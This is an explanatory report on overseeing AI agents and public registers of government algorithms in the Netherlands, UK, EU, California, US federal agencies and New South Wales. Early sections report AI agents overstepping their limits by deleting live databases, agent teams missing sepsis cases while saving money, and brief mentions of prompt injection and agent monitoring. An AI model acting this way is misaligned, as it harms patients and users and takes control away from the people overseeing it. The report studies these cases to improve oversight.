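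The ordinary team consisted of a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than five for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. An owner therefore could not have predicted a team's performance by testing one agent, or by testing a team on another task.

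Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had a Claude model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. The gap averaged 24 points across the five models and shrank to about four once the researchers accounted for the three behaviours. This is a statistical association, and it was much weaker in the news task. The explanation is still plausible, because each coder was following instructions to build one part.

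Group chats and mutual review did not reliably bring teams up to the level of a single agent, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. A safety document written by the project manager raised it by about 15 points on its own. Only using both reliably matched a single agent, and even then one model fell short in the news task.

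Human teams can also need someone to check their combined work, as DEWR's policy staff and lawyers did. The evidence here comes only from Claude models and from tasks designed to make the goals conflict. A team that missed more cases was also saving money, as its instructions asked. A hospital would surely want to decide for itself how many patients to miss to stay within a budget, but in the experiment the agents decided this while dividing up a programming job. A safety lead changes the outcome, but the lead is another agent, so the hospital still needs an employee who knows that this choice exists.

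### Identifiers, registries and activity records

Chan and colleagues proposed measures to make it clearer where, why, how and by whom agents are used. An agent identifier would show that an agent is involved in an interaction and identify it. Real-time monitoring would analyse the agent's activity as it happens, and activity logs would record it for later. They wanted more research before anyone adopted these measures, because detailed records of agents can reveal a lot about their users and give more power to the companies that hold the records.

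A separate identifier for the agent would have been useful in a case like Kiro's. If an agent acts with an engineer's login, the system may record its actions as the engineer's. Tokens like the one at PocketOS pose the same problem because they work for whoever presents them. An agent with its own identity can have narrower rights than the person who uses it, and investigators can tell their actions apart.

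A registry would link each identifier to an owner, a purpose and access rights. Its value would depend mostly on the access rights. Lemkin might have seen the risk if an entry for his agent had listed its permission to delete from the live database. He would not have seen it from an accurate description of the agent as writing code for an app. Registries would also miss agents that other agents create. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had started another one.

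Agents are easier to supervise than employees in one respect, because developers can design them to record everything they do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes this point but concludes that visibility is still limited, partly because agents work too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring. PocketOS, for example, lost its database in nine seconds. A perfect record would have helped the company understand the loss but not prevent it. Records may also be scattered. The company that runs an agent can generally see all the agent's actions, while a website or database the agent uses records only the requests it receives.

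Proposals for government support go back at least to *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), which recommended identifiers showing which developer is accountable for an agent. In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The draft was an early step towards a demonstration project with industry and imposed no requirements. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, NIST asked how organizations can keep someone accountable for actions an agent takes with human approval. It also asked how to stop prompt injection, in which instructions in the text an agent reads divert it from its task.

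After the Replit and Kiro incidents, the companies made more basic changes. Replit separated test data from live data, and Amazon required a second person to approve access to live systems. Both measures limit the damage from actions nobody foresaw, without requiring agents to identify themselves.

Such limits work only while people leave them on. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users require the agent to ask before it takes certain actions, but *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some programmers let it run unattended to save time. One of them, Alexey Grigorev, was updating a website when a setup mistake on his new laptop led the agent to treat the live site as safe to delete. It erased years of course data, which he recovered with help from AWS. Grigorev later wrote that by letting the agent both make and carry out the changes, he had removed the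 checks that should have prevented the deletion.

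## Public algorithm registers in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

Chan and colleagues proposed a registry for AI agents, and some governments already keep registers of their ordinary software. Amsterdam and Helsinki put lists of their algorithms online in 2020. The Dutch national government followed in 2022, partly because of a motion the MP Jesse Klaver put to parliament in January 2021, during the childcare benefit scandal. Anyone can search the national register and read what a ministry, agency or city has written about its algorithms. How much people learn about decisions depends on which systems officials list and how they describe them.

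### How a system gets into the Dutch register

According to a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, an organization first lists all its algorithms and AI systems, then decides which belong in the register. Its staff write, check and publish a description of each one selected. The interior ministry, which runs the register, also checks every entry before it appears, as the state secretary for digitalisation told senators in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025).

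Officials sort their systems into three categories. Category A is for AI systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, category B for "impactful" algorithms, and category C for anything an organization publishes for other reasons. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken reported two entries in A, ten in B and nine in C.

Category B, which covers impactful algorithms, matters most for finding out which decisions software makes. The Dutch Ministry of Defence defines an impactful algorithm as one that has direct legal consequences for people or influences how the government classifies them. The childcare benefit model would have met this definition because it scored applicants for risk.

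Schoof (2025), in *Brief van de minister-president, minister van Algemene Zaken*, told parliament that the Dutch prime minister's ministry had finished its inventory in 2024, assessed the impact of every algorithm it was using, and published the one that qualified. Larger organizations take much longer. The defence ministry began asking its units about their algorithms in late 2023 and expected to need until the end of 2025 just to identify the impactful ones.

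An organization can register a system only if somebody notices it, and this is hardest with purchased software. The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch Court of Audit, surveyed government bodies for *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024). One body warned that IT products increasingly contain AI, so an organization could easily acquire it without knowing. Suppliers had provided 29% of the AI systems that the surveyed bodies were using or testing.

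Each organization is also responsible for updating its entries and removing old ones. A new purchase or project gives officials a reason to recheck the register, and the prime minister's ministry has a process for assessing such initiatives. But when staff gradually stop rejecting a program's proposals, there is no purchase or project to prompt a check, so an accurate entry can become misleading without anyone noticing.

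### One entry, field by field

Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, a welfare model the city later scrapped, is a fair example of what readers can learn from a register. The table compares the entry's main information with what a welfare applicant would still need to know.

| Subject | What Amsterdam wrote | What an applicant would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identifying applications that need further investigation | Whether the model selected her application |
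| Data | 15 data points | Which of them led to her selection |
| Human review | An employee checks the selected applications | How often the employee disagrees with the model |
| Bias | Tests on characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality | Whether the version that assessed her was biased |
| Evaluation | A decision after the pilot on whether the method is better for residents | What the pilot found |

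The entry shows that software helps choose whom the city investigates. Parents in the childcare scandal could not have looked this up. A lawyer or journalist who reads the entry knows what to ask for, but it describes a system, so it cannot show what happened to any one applicant.

Other entries contain much less. *Beyond transparency*, an article in the consultancy KPMG's magazine *Compact*, gives the example of a number plate recognition algorithm. The register asks whether the use of an algorithm is proportionate, meaning that its benefits justify the intrusion. The organization using this one answered only, "No, this is an addition to manual enforcement." The answer doesn't show how the organization weighed the benefits against the intrusion, or whether it understood the question.

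### From all algorithms to the important ones

The interior ministry dates the Dutch register's launch to early 2022, while Compact writes that the government presented it in December 2022, with just over 100 algorithms from 12 organizations. On 15 February 2023 Alexandra van Huffelen, then state secretary for digitalisation, promised parliament that information on all government algorithms would be public by the end of that year.

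The government did not come close. It later concentrated on high-risk and impactful systems, and the deadlines moved.

| Who set the goal | What the register would include | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| State secretary, 2023 | All government algorithms | End of 2023 |
| All ministries | Their high-risk AI systems | End of 2025 |
| Education ministry | Its impactful algorithms | 1 July 2026 |
| Toeslagen | Its qualifying algorithms | During 2026 |

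The Dutch education ministry (OCW) had not finished its inventory when it set its deadline. Toeslagen, the agency at the centre of the childcare scandal, was due to finish a year later than the rest of the finance ministry.

The Dutch register held 675 algorithms on 1 January 2025 and 1,000 by 9 September, according to the interior ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). Members of parliament had asked whether registration should become a legal duty. The state secretary did not think it should for the time being, and preferred to develop standards that auditors could test. He also asked the government's internal auditors to examine whether the entries were complete and of good quality, three years after the launch.

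The number of entries is a poor measure of how much software the register covers, because one entry can cover several algorithms. The tax authority, for instance, identified 84 impactful algorithms. The Ministerie van Financiën reported in 2025 that staff had dealt with 39 of them and grouped some together, which produced 35 entries. Grouping similar algorithms can make a register easier to read, but judging its coverage then requires an independent list of what the government uses.

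### The Court of Audit's survey

The Algemene Rekenkamer's 2024 survey is the closest thing to such a list. The Rekenkamer asked 70 government bodies to name every AI system they were using or had experimented with in the previous five years. All 70 answered, naming 433 systems in total. They were using 120, were still experimenting with 167 and had stopped work on 141, while the status of the other five was unknown. Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5%, were in the register.

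That percentage exaggerates the gap, because the 433 include abandoned experiments and not every system had to be registered. Still, the register listed only 22 systems, so it covered at most 18% of the 120 in use. Some senators later misread the 5% figure and wrote that it was the share of high-risk systems the government had registered, which the auditors had not calculated.

The survey also showed how little some organizations knew about their own systems. Of the 287 systems in use or on trial, 155 (54%) had no demonstrable risk assessment. For 81 of these, the organizations said they had not made an assessment, and for the other 74 they did not know whether anyone had. Some explained that an experiment was too early for an assessment or that a system used no personal data. But a third of the 30 systems that organizations themselves considered high-risk also had none. For 42 of the 120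 systems in use, the organization did not know whether the system performed as expected.

Risk classification was also uncertain. Of three organizations that used AI to compare fingerprints, one classified it as minimal-risk, one as limited-risk and one as high-risk. They may have used it for different purposes, which can affect the legal category. But the Algemene Rekenkamer pointed out that organizations have an incentive to choose a lower category, because high-risk systems must meet strict requirements.

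These figures are probably too low. The auditors relied on what the organizations reported and did not check whether the lists were complete. They excluded military systems and civil servants' personal use of chatbots. More importantly, they counted only AI, which they defined as software that learns its instructions from data. The Australian software that cancelled benefits unlawfully followed rules that programmers had written, so a survey like this would have missed it.

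### Customs: hundreds of rules under one name

In *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026), the auditors returned to particular algorithms and examined how Dutch customs selects shipments of strategic goods for inspection. Strategic goods are military goods and goods with both civilian and military uses, and exporters may need a licence to ship them.

Customs uses thousands of risk profiles, which are fairly simple and do not learn from data. Each one compares declarations with conditions that staff have chosen, such as the type of goods or the countries of the sender and recipient. When a declaration matches, customs normally orders an inspection. Hundreds of the profiles concern strategic goods, but customs presents these to the public as a single algorithm.

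There are good reasons to describe the profiles as a group, because hundreds of nearly identical descriptions would be tedious to read and a smuggler who knew the exact conditions could avoid meeting them. The auditors also withheld such details for security reasons. But each profile has its own decision rule, and a group description cannot show whether any of the rules works.

The Algemene Rekenkamer found no evidence showing how many of customs' active profiles had ever matched a shipment of strategic goods. When a profile did match one, it was unclear whether anyone had inspected the shipment and what they had found. Most of the profiles the auditors examined closely matched at most one declaration in 2024. Of the rest, one was set up incorrectly, and that mistake caused all but one of its matches. Another had 31 matches, some of which customs considered justified.

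Customs had a procedure for evaluating profiles by what inspectors found, but in the evaluations that the auditors saw, staff had mainly counted matches and inspections. A badly designed profile can produce plenty of both. An inspector who opens a container and finds nothing unusual has learned something about the profile, but there was no clear evidence that this information reached the people who could improve it.

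The risk to privacy seemed lower than with the childcare model, since the profiles target goods and use no sensitive personal data. But a declaration can identify a self-employed trader, and customs did not know how many such people it was checking. The auditors concluded that customs did not understand the risks of its algorithm well enough. In August 2026 the finance ministry followed up with a letter to parliament, *Verzending vertrouwelijke brief over risicoprofielen Douane* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), about sending it confidential information on the profiles. Confidential disclosure lets members of parliament review sensitive rules without publishing them, but the traders whom customs inspects still cannot see them.

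### The police: profiles that expire

The police system iTrechter analyses data from sensors such as roadside cameras that read number plates. It contains several profiles of criminal behaviour and alerts officers when a vehicle matches one. The officers decide which alerts to follow up, and a single match is not enough for them to use their police powers.

The auditors were more positive about this system. They tested 48 risks for *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* (Algemene Rekenkamer) and found that the police fully or partly controlled most of them. A public prosecutor must approve each profile in advance, and no profile may run for more than a year. The motorway team that the auditors studied regularly discussed its profiles with the people who built them and changed them based on experience.

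The time limit is a simple way to stop rules from staying in force after the reasons for them have gone. If the hypothetical lender's cut-off of 580 had expired after a year, someone would have had to justify it before the card team could copy it. A public register does not force anyone to justify a rule, because the software keeps running even when its entry is out of date.

The police do not generally track what alerts lead to, so they cannot establish how many alerts officers followed up or how many of those produced a result. They had also never carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires for iTrechter. The software is out of date, and the police have been trying to replace it for five years.

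The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) contains the auditors' answers to members of parliament who asked for more detail. For about half of the profiles examined, the police had not explicitly justified the need for the personal data they used. They had objective grounds for the characteristics in the profiles, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination. But they had taken no measures against indirect discrimination through proxies. Officers try to adjust a profile when they notice that it singles out a particular group, but without records of the outcomes they may easily miss this.

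### The British standard

The British government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithmic tools, in November 2021. A short summary explains each tool to the public, and a longer section covers its owner, data, role in decisions and risks. In February 2024 the government announced that all central departments would have to use the standard, as a matter of government policy rather than statute.

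The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. As with Australia's "key factor" test, officials must know how much weight their colleagues give a tool to tell whether it needs a record.

Departments were slow to comply. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025, almost a year after the announcement. Amsterdam and other Dutch bodies had published 675 by then, but the totals are not directly comparable because the Dutch register includes local government and uses different criteria.

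Outsiders discovered some of the most consequential British tools without the register. The campaign group Privacy International used freedom of information requests to obtain documents about a Home Office tool that recommends action in immigration cases. According to the group, officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but could accept one with a click. Such details would help a reader judge whether the tool supports a decision or effectively makes it.

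The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal analysis of a model that the Department for Work and Pensions used to look for fraud in applications for benefit advances. The analysis showed that the model selected some groups, including some age groups and nationalities, more often than others. The charity also keeps its own list of automated government tools, *Tracking Automated Government*. A government could compare its official register with such lists to find systems that its departments have left out.

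### What a register is for

The disagreement about the purpose of registers began with the first two, in Amsterdam and Helsinki. The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed them in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020). He thought the cities had set a good example by telling residents which AI systems they used and letting residents respond. On this view, openness gives people a reason to trust the systems and a way to challenge them.

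Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021). They agreed that the registers could teach outsiders something about how cities use AI, but pointed out that each listed only a limited number of systems. They argued that a public list makes AI seem normal and takes it out of its political setting, which encourages what they called "ethics theater". A city can respond to questions about an algorithm by publishing a description of it, without considering whether it should use the algorithm at all.

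The Dutch evidence partly supports both sides. Customs could publicly describe its profiles as one algorithm without knowing how well they worked, so publishing a description is no substitute for testing. But a register does not have to prevent scrutiny, since Amsterdam listed Smart Check and still abandoned it. Cath and Jansen's warning applies most strongly where no auditor, journalist or council member follows up on an entry.

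Compact raises the more practical objection that a person whose application has failed wants to know why, and is unlikely to search a government website for a general description of the software. Dutch senators made a similar point in 2025 and asked the government to consider French law. As they described it, French authorities must tell people when a decision is based on an algorithm and explain in plain language what part it played, and a decision without this notice is invalid. The Dutch government was still analysing responses to a public consultation on the subject.

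Such a notice reaches the person affected, and the threat of invalidity gives officials a strong reason to know when they are using an algorithm. Organizations risk much less by omitting a system from the Dutch register. A notice could refer the reader to the register entry, an idea the state secretary also mentioned.

### Whether compiling entries teaches agencies anything

*Beyond transparency* argues that a register's main value is internal. An organization that has to describe its algorithms must first find them, name someone responsible for each and assess the risks. KPMG sells advice on this work, so it stands to gain from the argument, but the reasoning is plausible. Banks keep inventories of their models for similar reasons.

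There is some evidence that the process makes gaps visible. Before the Algemene Rekenkamer's survey, nobody had an overview of AI in the Dutch central government. Through the survey, organizations learned that they did not know whether 74 of their systems had a risk assessment. The tax authority now has a list of 84 impactful algorithms to work through. In 2025 the interior ministry saw greater awareness and maturity in how public bodies use algorithms, though it credited other assessment tools and the AI Act as well as the register.

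It is harder to show that anyone discovered an automated decision while compiling an entry. The prime minister's ministry found one impactful algorithm, but Schoof did not say whether his officials already knew about it. The best test would be for staff to list the systems they believe are making decisions, then search contracts, software and office procedures, and publish any differences between the list and what they found.

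*Beyond transparency* estimates that each register entry takes several days, because specialists from different departments have to contribute. At three days each, 1,000 entries would take one person about 14 working years, which is modest when spread across an entire government. Keeping the entries accurate would take more work but could also be more useful, because officials would have to check repeatedly what each system now does. Legislatures can also require such surveys by law, as California's has done.

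### The European database

The EU's AI Act will make registration a legal duty, which it is not under the Dutch and British registers. Suppliers of most high-risk systems in sensitive areas, such as access to benefits, recruitment and credit, will have to enter them in a European database before putting them on the market. Public bodies will also have to register their use of such systems. Entries about policing, migration and border control will go into a section that only authorities can see.

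Governments expected this registration duty to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Registration depends on a system being classed as high-risk, so for most public bodies the duty will probably take effect in practice in December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Under the original timetable, high-risk systems that governments were already using had until August 2030 to comply with the Act.

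The database will cover less than its name might suggest. A company that sells AI-based credit scores will have to register its system, but private lenders that use the scores will not have to register themselves. Someone refused a loan could therefore find the supplier without learning which banks rely on its scores or where they set their cut-offs. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. Nor does it apply to software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably does not cover the customs profiles and would not cover the invented lender's cut-off of 580.

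The Dutch tax authority identified 84 impactful algorithms but no high-risk AI systems. If those classifications are correct, none of the 84 will have to appear in the European database. In that case, the public will still depend on the national register to learn about them, and no Dutch law requires the authority to use it.

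## Government inventories: California's count from none to six

In January 2025 California's state government told its legislature that it used no high-risk automated decision systems. In June 2026 it reported six. Prison staff had been using one of them, an assessment called COMPAS, for at least ten years, and the legal definition was the same both times.

Both counts come from a decision inventory that state law requires. Banks keep similar lists of their models for their own management, and some governments publish registers. California's inventory goes to two legislative committees, which depend on agencies to identify which of their own software meets a legal definition.

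### What the law covers

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023), or AB 302, requires the state's Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose.

The law defines an automated decision system as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. The process must produce a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. A system is high-risk if it is used in decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, such as those that affect access to housing, education, jobs, credit or health care, or that concern criminal justice.

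The words "assist or replace" make this definition broad, because a system can be high-risk even if a person makes every final decision. But software that only applies rules written by programmers, like the program that cancelled Australian benefits, may not count as any of the four listed technologies.

The inventory must describe the decisions each system makes or supports, its benefits, the alternatives, any research on how well it works, the data it uses and the safeguards. The law does not require the inventory to include when an agency began using the system, how many people it affects or how often staff reject its output.

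### The first survey

The California Department of Technology emailed instructions to 204 agencies and put the definition on the reporting form. Its report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), records replies from 198 of them (97%), including the corrections and employment departments. No agency reported a high-risk system, although the report describes fraud detection as a useful application of automated decision systems.

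Journalists already knew of systems that seemed to qualify. According to CalMatters (2025), the corrections department scored most prisoners on their risk of reoffending. Over the 2020 holidays, the employment department paused unemployment benefits on 1.1 million claims after software from Thomson Reuters scored claimants for fraud. A state analysis later found that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. In 2025 the employment department would not tell reporters whether it still used the software.

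Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies had to interpret the law themselves and that he relied on them to report accurately. Even when an agency had a contract for a system, his department did not know whether or how the agency was using it.

### How none became six

The California Department of Technology sent its second survey to 182 agencies, fewer than the first mainly because it now counted the California State University once instead of campus by campus. It received 175 replies and excused the other seven agencies, four of which were covered by another agency's reply. The resulting *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* lists six systems in use at three agencies.

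| System | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Recommends rehabilitation programmes for prisoners |
| California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) | Corrections | Scores the risk of a felony arrest within three years of release on parole |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends responses to parole violations, and whether to end someone's parole |
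| Proctorio | State University | Flags possible cheating in online exams |
| Turnitin AI detection | State University | Estimates whether a student used AI to write an assignment |
| Thomson Reuters Fraud Detect | Employment | Sorts unemployment claims by their risk of fraud |

A fourth agency, the cannabis regulator, was developing a tool to check whether packaging appeals to children. The university also reported a chatbot that one campus had tested for screening job applications and then dropped.

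KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* reports that the department attributed the longer list to evaluating the replies more thoroughly and meeting agencies to question them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the interviews shortened the list. By its own account, the department interviewed only agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Ten agencies had reported 15 systems, and six of those agencies then withdrew all seven of theirs. The department describes no interviews with the 165 agencies that replied and reported nothing.

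The increase must therefore have come from agencies that changed their answers before anyone interviewed them. They may have read the instructions more carefully or been embarrassed by press coverage of the first report. Neither the corrections department nor the employment department explains in its entries why it had earlier answered "none".

### What the longer list reveals

The most informative of the new entries is for the CSRA, a tool that scores each person from 1 to 5 based on age, sex and criminal record. Anyone who scores 5 is ineligible for the state's community re-entry programmes and faces "High Control" supervision on parole. This rule is as definite as the invented lender's cut-off of 580, and it was missing from the first inventory.

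Staff can override a COMPAS result if they think it doesn't fit the prisoner, but they cannot change an automated CSRA score. Anyone appealing a CSRA score must write to the county that reported the criminal record. The parole system also uses the score when it recommends a response to a violation or an end to parole. A mistake in one county's records could therefore keep a person out of a programme, increase their supervision and then count against ending their parole.

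A prisoner's lawyer can learn all this from the inventory, but not how many people score 5. The corrections department also monitors how often parole staff depart from the recommended response to a violation, but the inventory omits that figure, which would help show whether the software assists these decisions or effectively makes them.

### One fraud screen, two answers

Each agency decides for itself whether a system meets the definition. Agencies that need help interpreting the law should ask their own lawyers, according to the California Department of Technology's guidance for the survey, *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Data Collection*.

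In the second survey, the department did ask follow-up questions about the systems agencies had reported. It asked whether the relevant features were switched on, whether the system materially affected people, and in what area of life. It also asked whether staff used a simplified output for "immediate decision making" or a more complex output as part of a wider review.

This last question is a poor test of whether a system meets the law's definition, because a score that staff consider alongside other evidence still assists their decision. An agency could easily take the question to mean that its system falls outside the definition if staff also consider other evidence.

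A lawyer could argue for or against counting the unemployment fraud screen in the inventory. The screen compares claimants' details with outside data and rates claims as high, medium or low risk. Staff use the results to decide whether to ask a claimant for more information.

| Part of the definition | Argument for reporting the screen | Argument for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified output | It rates each claim high, medium or low | It also produces profiles and network analysis, which are complex |
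| Assists or replaces discretion | It helps staff choose whom to question | It is one of many factors, and staff review all its output |
| Significant effect | A claimant may wait for benefits or lose them | Asking for documents does not decide a claim |
| Area of life | The areas named in the law are only examples | Unemployment benefits are not among them |

The case for reporting the fraud screen is much stronger. The law covers systems that "assist" decisions, and it introduces its list of areas with "including", which suggests the list is not exhaustive. The department's guidance says agencies should report a system whose recommendations staff rely on when approving or denying benefits. The fraud screen recommends scrutiny instead of denial, but scrutiny alone can delay payments, as it did for California claimants in 2020 and for Dutch parents whom a model selected for checks.

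In 2026 the employment department accepted that the screen was high-risk, but it still described the screen's output as one of many factors. An agency could have used the arguments in the right-hand column to answer "none" without saying anything false about its software.

Most of the seven withdrawn entries were easier to judge. They included a cybersecurity product, two transport research tools, and a camera system whose automated features were switched off. A funding portal run by the state's health care access agency was a harder case. The agency said the portal did not use machine learning, statistical modelling, AI or data analytics "in determining eligibility". If it uses fixed rules instead, it could still refuse applicants automatically. The Department of Technology agreed with all seven withdrawals, and under the law's definition it may well have been right about the portal.

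### Who does not have to report

AB 302 leaves out the University of California, the legislature, the courts and most state boards, though it covers the parole board and the professional licensing boards under the Department of Consumer Affairs. Local governments and school districts don't have to report either, CalMatters notes. A risk score used by a state prison would therefore belong in the inventory, but one used by a county court or a city police force would not.

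It is not always clear, even to people who follow the subject, which agencies must report to the department. The department's first report lists a reply from Covered California, the state's health insurance marketplace, and its second lists Covered California among the agencies that must respond. CalMatters, however, wrote that the marketplace did not have to report.

The law is also unclear about tax-related systems, which the second report notes are not among its six named areas. The employment department and the cannabis regulator reported theirs under categories they added, but another agency could take the list as a reason not to report.

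The inventory also leaves out several of the state's generative AI projects, according to KPBS. These include a pilot to help businesses file taxes and an assistant called Poppy, which state employees can use to draft documents and research policy. Such tools may not meet the definition while staff use them only for drafting, but that could change if staff start to rely on them to assess people. In 2023 the governor ordered a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, but the technology department refused to give CalMatters a copy, citing security.

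### The cost of checking what officially did not exist

In 2024, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed that state agencies assess the risks of algorithms that can make a "consequential decision" about someone's life. Legislative staff analysed the proposal three times and concluded that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with ongoing costs in the billions.

Those estimates are hard to reconcile with an inventory of zero. An anonymous source familiar with the analyses told CalMatters that the two definitions were nearly the same and that the two statements could not both be true. The people who wrote the analyses did not respond to CalMatters. Porat could not fully explain the conflict but suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems.

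At $200 million a year, the assessments would cost more than $33 million for each of the six reported systems. Either the analysts expected far more systems than agencies have reported, or their estimates were much too high. Cost is a fair objection to detailed assessments, which take more work than a list, but legislators cannot weigh it without a reliable count of the systems to be assessed.

Another bill, SB 1248, would have barred state employees from using an automated system as the sole basis for a decision. It died in the appropriations process in May 2026, a month before the second inventory came out. Legislators considering a similar bill could now ask whether it would allow the exclusion of everyone with a CSRA score of 5.

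### The federal list of AI uses

Under a 2020 executive order and later rules, US federal agencies must instead list their uses of AI, whether or not these affect decisions about people. One agency might list a tool for counting seabirds in drone photographs, and another might list a model for assessing prisoners.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined early versions of these lists. GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) found 1,241 uses at 20 agencies, but only five had given complete information. For 346 uses, the agency had not said whether the system was planned or already running. The Department of Veterans Affairs had entered "FDA approved" in the status field, which was not one of the options.

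Agencies also listed things that did not belong. Nine included a total of 277 research projects, which the instructions excluded. Four listed some uses under duplicate names, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. Officials blamed staff errors and differing interpretations of the instructions, among other causes.

GAO compared the lists with the official instructions, which is a good way to find blank fields but not missing systems. An earlier GAO review, in 2021, came closer to testing what agencies knew. It found that most federal agencies with law enforcement officers did not track which of other organizations' facial recognition systems their employees used.

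The latest edition, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half of them, 1,818, were deployed or in pilots. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69% and the number of agencies at 41. Its growth figure implies a 2024 total of about 2,100 rather than 1,757.

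FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, whether the growth came from better reporting or from new uses. "It's probably both and also NASA," she replied.

The 445 uses that agencies classed as "high-impact" matter more to people affected by decisions than the total does. The test for this category became narrower between 2024, when it covered uses that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and 2025, when the output had to be "the principal basis" for the outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including nine that the Justice Department used in law enforcement. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

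Agencies also apply the test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement classed uses as not high-impact if their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, classed uses as high-impact although it noted that their output was not the sole basis for action. Two Justice Department offices appear to have listed the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one classed it as high-impact.

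When agencies label a use high-impact, they must also describe its testing, monitoring and appeals. They left out some of the required details for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed.

The Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community are exempt, so the list would not have included the military's use of Maven. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies certify that they have uses of ordinary commercial software without listing each one, unless a use is high-impact. If a manager used an everyday chatbot to rank job applicants, the agency would probably have to list it, but would do so only if someone there knew about it and recognised its importance.

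### New South Wales brings in outsiders

In March 2024 the Australian state of New South Wales published a list that did not depend entirely on what agencies volunteered. The state's ombudsman had commissioned university researchers to find out how state bodies and local councils used automation in decisions about people.

*Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) used a deliberately broad definition that included software that made final decisions, recommended them, guided staff through them or gathered facts for them, with or without AI. The researchers surveyed officials, searched public documents and studied a few systems closely.

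Many officials resisted the label, preferring to call their software a "workflow system" or an "online registration system", and some thought only software that replaced a human decision-maker should count. The researchers responded with a table of examples and rules of thumb, and kept talking to the people filling in the survey.

Only 77 of the 206 state bodies (37%) replied, but they reported 136 systems. Of the 35 local councils that replied, 14 reported another 77 systems, for a total of 213. California's first survey had a 97% response rate and found no systems, so a high response rate is little evidence that agencies understood the question.

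The ombudsman then noticed obvious gaps. He sent every department the answers from its part of the government, told it he planned to publish them, and asked what was missing. All the departments replied, including those that had ignored the survey. The NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024) lists 275 systems, a net increase of 62.

Few departments had a single unit that knew about all their systems. In some agencies, the survey led technology, legal and operational staff to discuss automation with each other for the first time, a discussion that would also have helped DEWR's policy staff and lawyers.

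The case studies found problems that a list would miss. One system automatically registered births when a parent's details matched hospital records. Nobody was checking the names, so a journalist managed to register a baby as "Methamphetamine Rules", even though state law prohibits obscene or offensive names. An entry saying that the system registers births would have been accurate but would not have revealed the missing check.

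### Why the document search found most

The researchers also searched official websites and annual reports for words such as "algorithm" and "automate", and added procurement data. They found another 702 potential systems this way, according to Cyber Daily.

| Method | Who judged what counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, first survey | Each agency | No high-risk systems |
| California, second survey | Each agency, with follow-up questions if it reported a system | 6 high-risk systems in use |
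| US federal inventory, 2025 | Each agency | 3,611 AI uses, 445 of them high-impact |
| New South Wales, survey | Each agency, with examples from researchers | 213 systems |
| New South Wales, after the ombudsman's letters | Each agency, after seeing its earlier answers | 275 systems |
| New South Wales, document search | The researchers | 702 more potential systems |

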